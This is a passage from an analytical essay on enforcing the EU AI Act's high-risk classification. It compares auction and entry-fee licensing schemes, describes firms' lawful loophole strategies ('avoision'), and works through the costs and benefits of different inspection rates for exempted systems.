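A regulator can also make correct classification more attractive. In Bornstein, Che and colleagues' *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), companies pay to make their models compliant and submit them to a regulator, which bars any model below a minimum standard. The regulator then pairs the remaining models at random and gives the company with the more compliant model in each pair a bonus, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Companies don't get back what they spent whether they win or lose, so the scheme is an all-pay auction. Under a minimum standard alone, companies do just enough to pass. In simulations, adding the bonus raised compliance spending by up to 20% and participation by up to 15%.

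For the software company, a 50% chance of a €10,000 tax credit would lower the net cost of complying to €35,400 and p* from 35% to 31%. The gain is modest, and the authority would have to pay honest providers too. The model also assumes that the law requires every developer to submit its AI model, which removes the decision that causes misclassification.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fine with an entry fee. Each provider pays to enter the market and chooses a licence that ties its earnings to its system's test results. The regulator needs no access to the model's inner workings. Suppose the fee is €100,000 and the best licence is worth €1 million if the system passes. If a non-compliant system has at most a one-in-ten chance of passing, its provider expects to earn no more than the fee and has no reason to enter. A compliant provider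 is more likely to pass, so it enters.

Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can keep out every non-compliant provider without excluding any compliant ones only if every random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant (and the set of non-compliant systems includes its own boundary). Checklists usually don't meet this condition. Suppose a rule requires 70% accuracy for men and for women. One model scores 90% for men and 60% for women, another scores the reverse, and both fail. A provider that sends each applicant to one of the two models at random scores 75% for both groups and passes, though neither model has improved. The regulator can ban such mixtures, but it then also excludes some compliant providers.

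The scheme would suit duties that concern measurable results, such as New York's impact ratios. It would be less useful for Article 6(3), because testing a tool's output cannot show whether the tool performs a "preparatory task". That depends on the tool's purpose and on how recruiters use it.

### Lawful ways around the rules

The calculations so far give the company two choices, to comply or to break the law. Yew and colleagues describe a third, which they call avoision, an established term for conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They sort the possibilities under the AI Act by what the firm is trying to avoid:

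- **The Act's scope.** A firm could add a human who passes on the software's advice, or a layer of simple rules, and argue that the result is no longer an AI system.
- **The full set of duties.** A firm could present commercial work as scientific research, or release a model as open source while keeping back what others need to use it.
- **A stricter category.** A firm could sell an education product as a general-purpose model, or define its intended purpose so narrowly that its customers become the providers.

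They compare the last group with Chrysler's design of a car whose dimensions let it count as a light truck under American environmental rules. To avoid a tax on trucks, the company imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then took out the seats.

Suppose a redesign and legal advice cost the software company €15,000. Compliance costs €40,400, so any regime that raises the expected cost of misclassifying above €15,000 pushes the company towards the redesign. Every design in the table does this except the sixfold fine on its own. More checks and larger fines cannot remove this incentive, because a firm that has stayed within the law owes no fine. Legislators can reduce it by stating that a system with a human or rule-based layer on top is still covered, as Yew and colleagues recommend, or by making compliance cheaper.

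Their list is mostly a forecast, because they found little documented avoision under the Act and relied on examples from other fields. They accept that courts may reject some of the arguments, and they note that exploiting a loophole sometimes produces useful innovation.

### When enforcement costs more than it saves

Stricter enforcement also changes what honest companies do. Under Article 80, a provider that thinks there is a 30% chance its tool is high-risk can claim the exemption in good faith and, if it turns out to be wrong, pay only the cost of complying. If the authority instead checks one exemption in four each year and imposes the sixfold fine on every provider it finds in the wrong class, claiming the exemption has an expected cost of about €45,000. The provider would then pay €40,400 to comply with duties it probably doesn't owe. Any provider that sees more than a 27% chance of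 being wrong would also comply.

A vaguer definition puts more providers in this group. The European Union acknowledged the problem in the preamble to its 2026 reform, which narrowed the definition of a "safety component" because the old one risked extending the high-risk class further than was justified. A fine that applies regardless of intent is therefore easier to defend for breaking clear rules, such as the ban on exempting systems that profile people, than for misinterpreting "preparatory task".

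Other providers would leave the market, since a tool that would earn €35,000 over its life is not worth selling if complying costs €40,400. Society benefits if the tool would have done serious harm, but loses out if it would have saved employers time and harmed nobody. Bova and colleagues found the same trade-off in their model, where a government inspector who always inspects thoroughly deters unsafe development best but also slows companies whose risks are worth taking. They judged a detection rate of about 60% to be best for their chosen parameters.

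Checks also cost money, so the best number of violations is usually above zero. Suppose the register holds 2,000 exempt systems, and 400 of their providers would deliberately misclassify if nobody checked. Their break-even probabilities are spread evenly between zero and 60%. Each check costs €8,000. Each system that complies prevents €100,000 of harm at a cost of €40,400, for a net gain of €59,600. The table covers four years and counts only providers that comply from the start.

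| Share of exemptions checked each year | Cost of checks | Providers deterred | Gain from their compliance | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 20 | €3.2 million | 85 | €5.1 million | +€1.9 million |
| One in seven | €9.1 million | 220 | €13.1 million | +€4.0 million |
| One in four | €16.0 million | 345 | €20.6 million | +€4.6 million |
| One in two | €32.0 million | 400 | €23.8 million | −€8.2 million |

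One in four is the best of these four rates, though it leaves 55 providers misclassifying. Doubling it would cost €16 million and get those 55 to comply, which is worth €3.3 million. Counting the systems that examiners find and correct would add some value to the first three rows, which makes the case for moderate checking slightly stronger.

The result depends heavily on the cost of each check and the harm per system. If each check cost €22,400, the amount German tax offices spent on an evasion case they detected themselves, none of the four checking rates would pay for itself. An authority would then do better with cheaper sources of information, such as customer reports that a computer can match against the register. If the harm is €50,000 per system, compliance is worth only €9,600 more than it costs, and even checking one exemption in 20 loses money. At €500,000, checking half of the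 exemptions every year gives the best result of the four rates.
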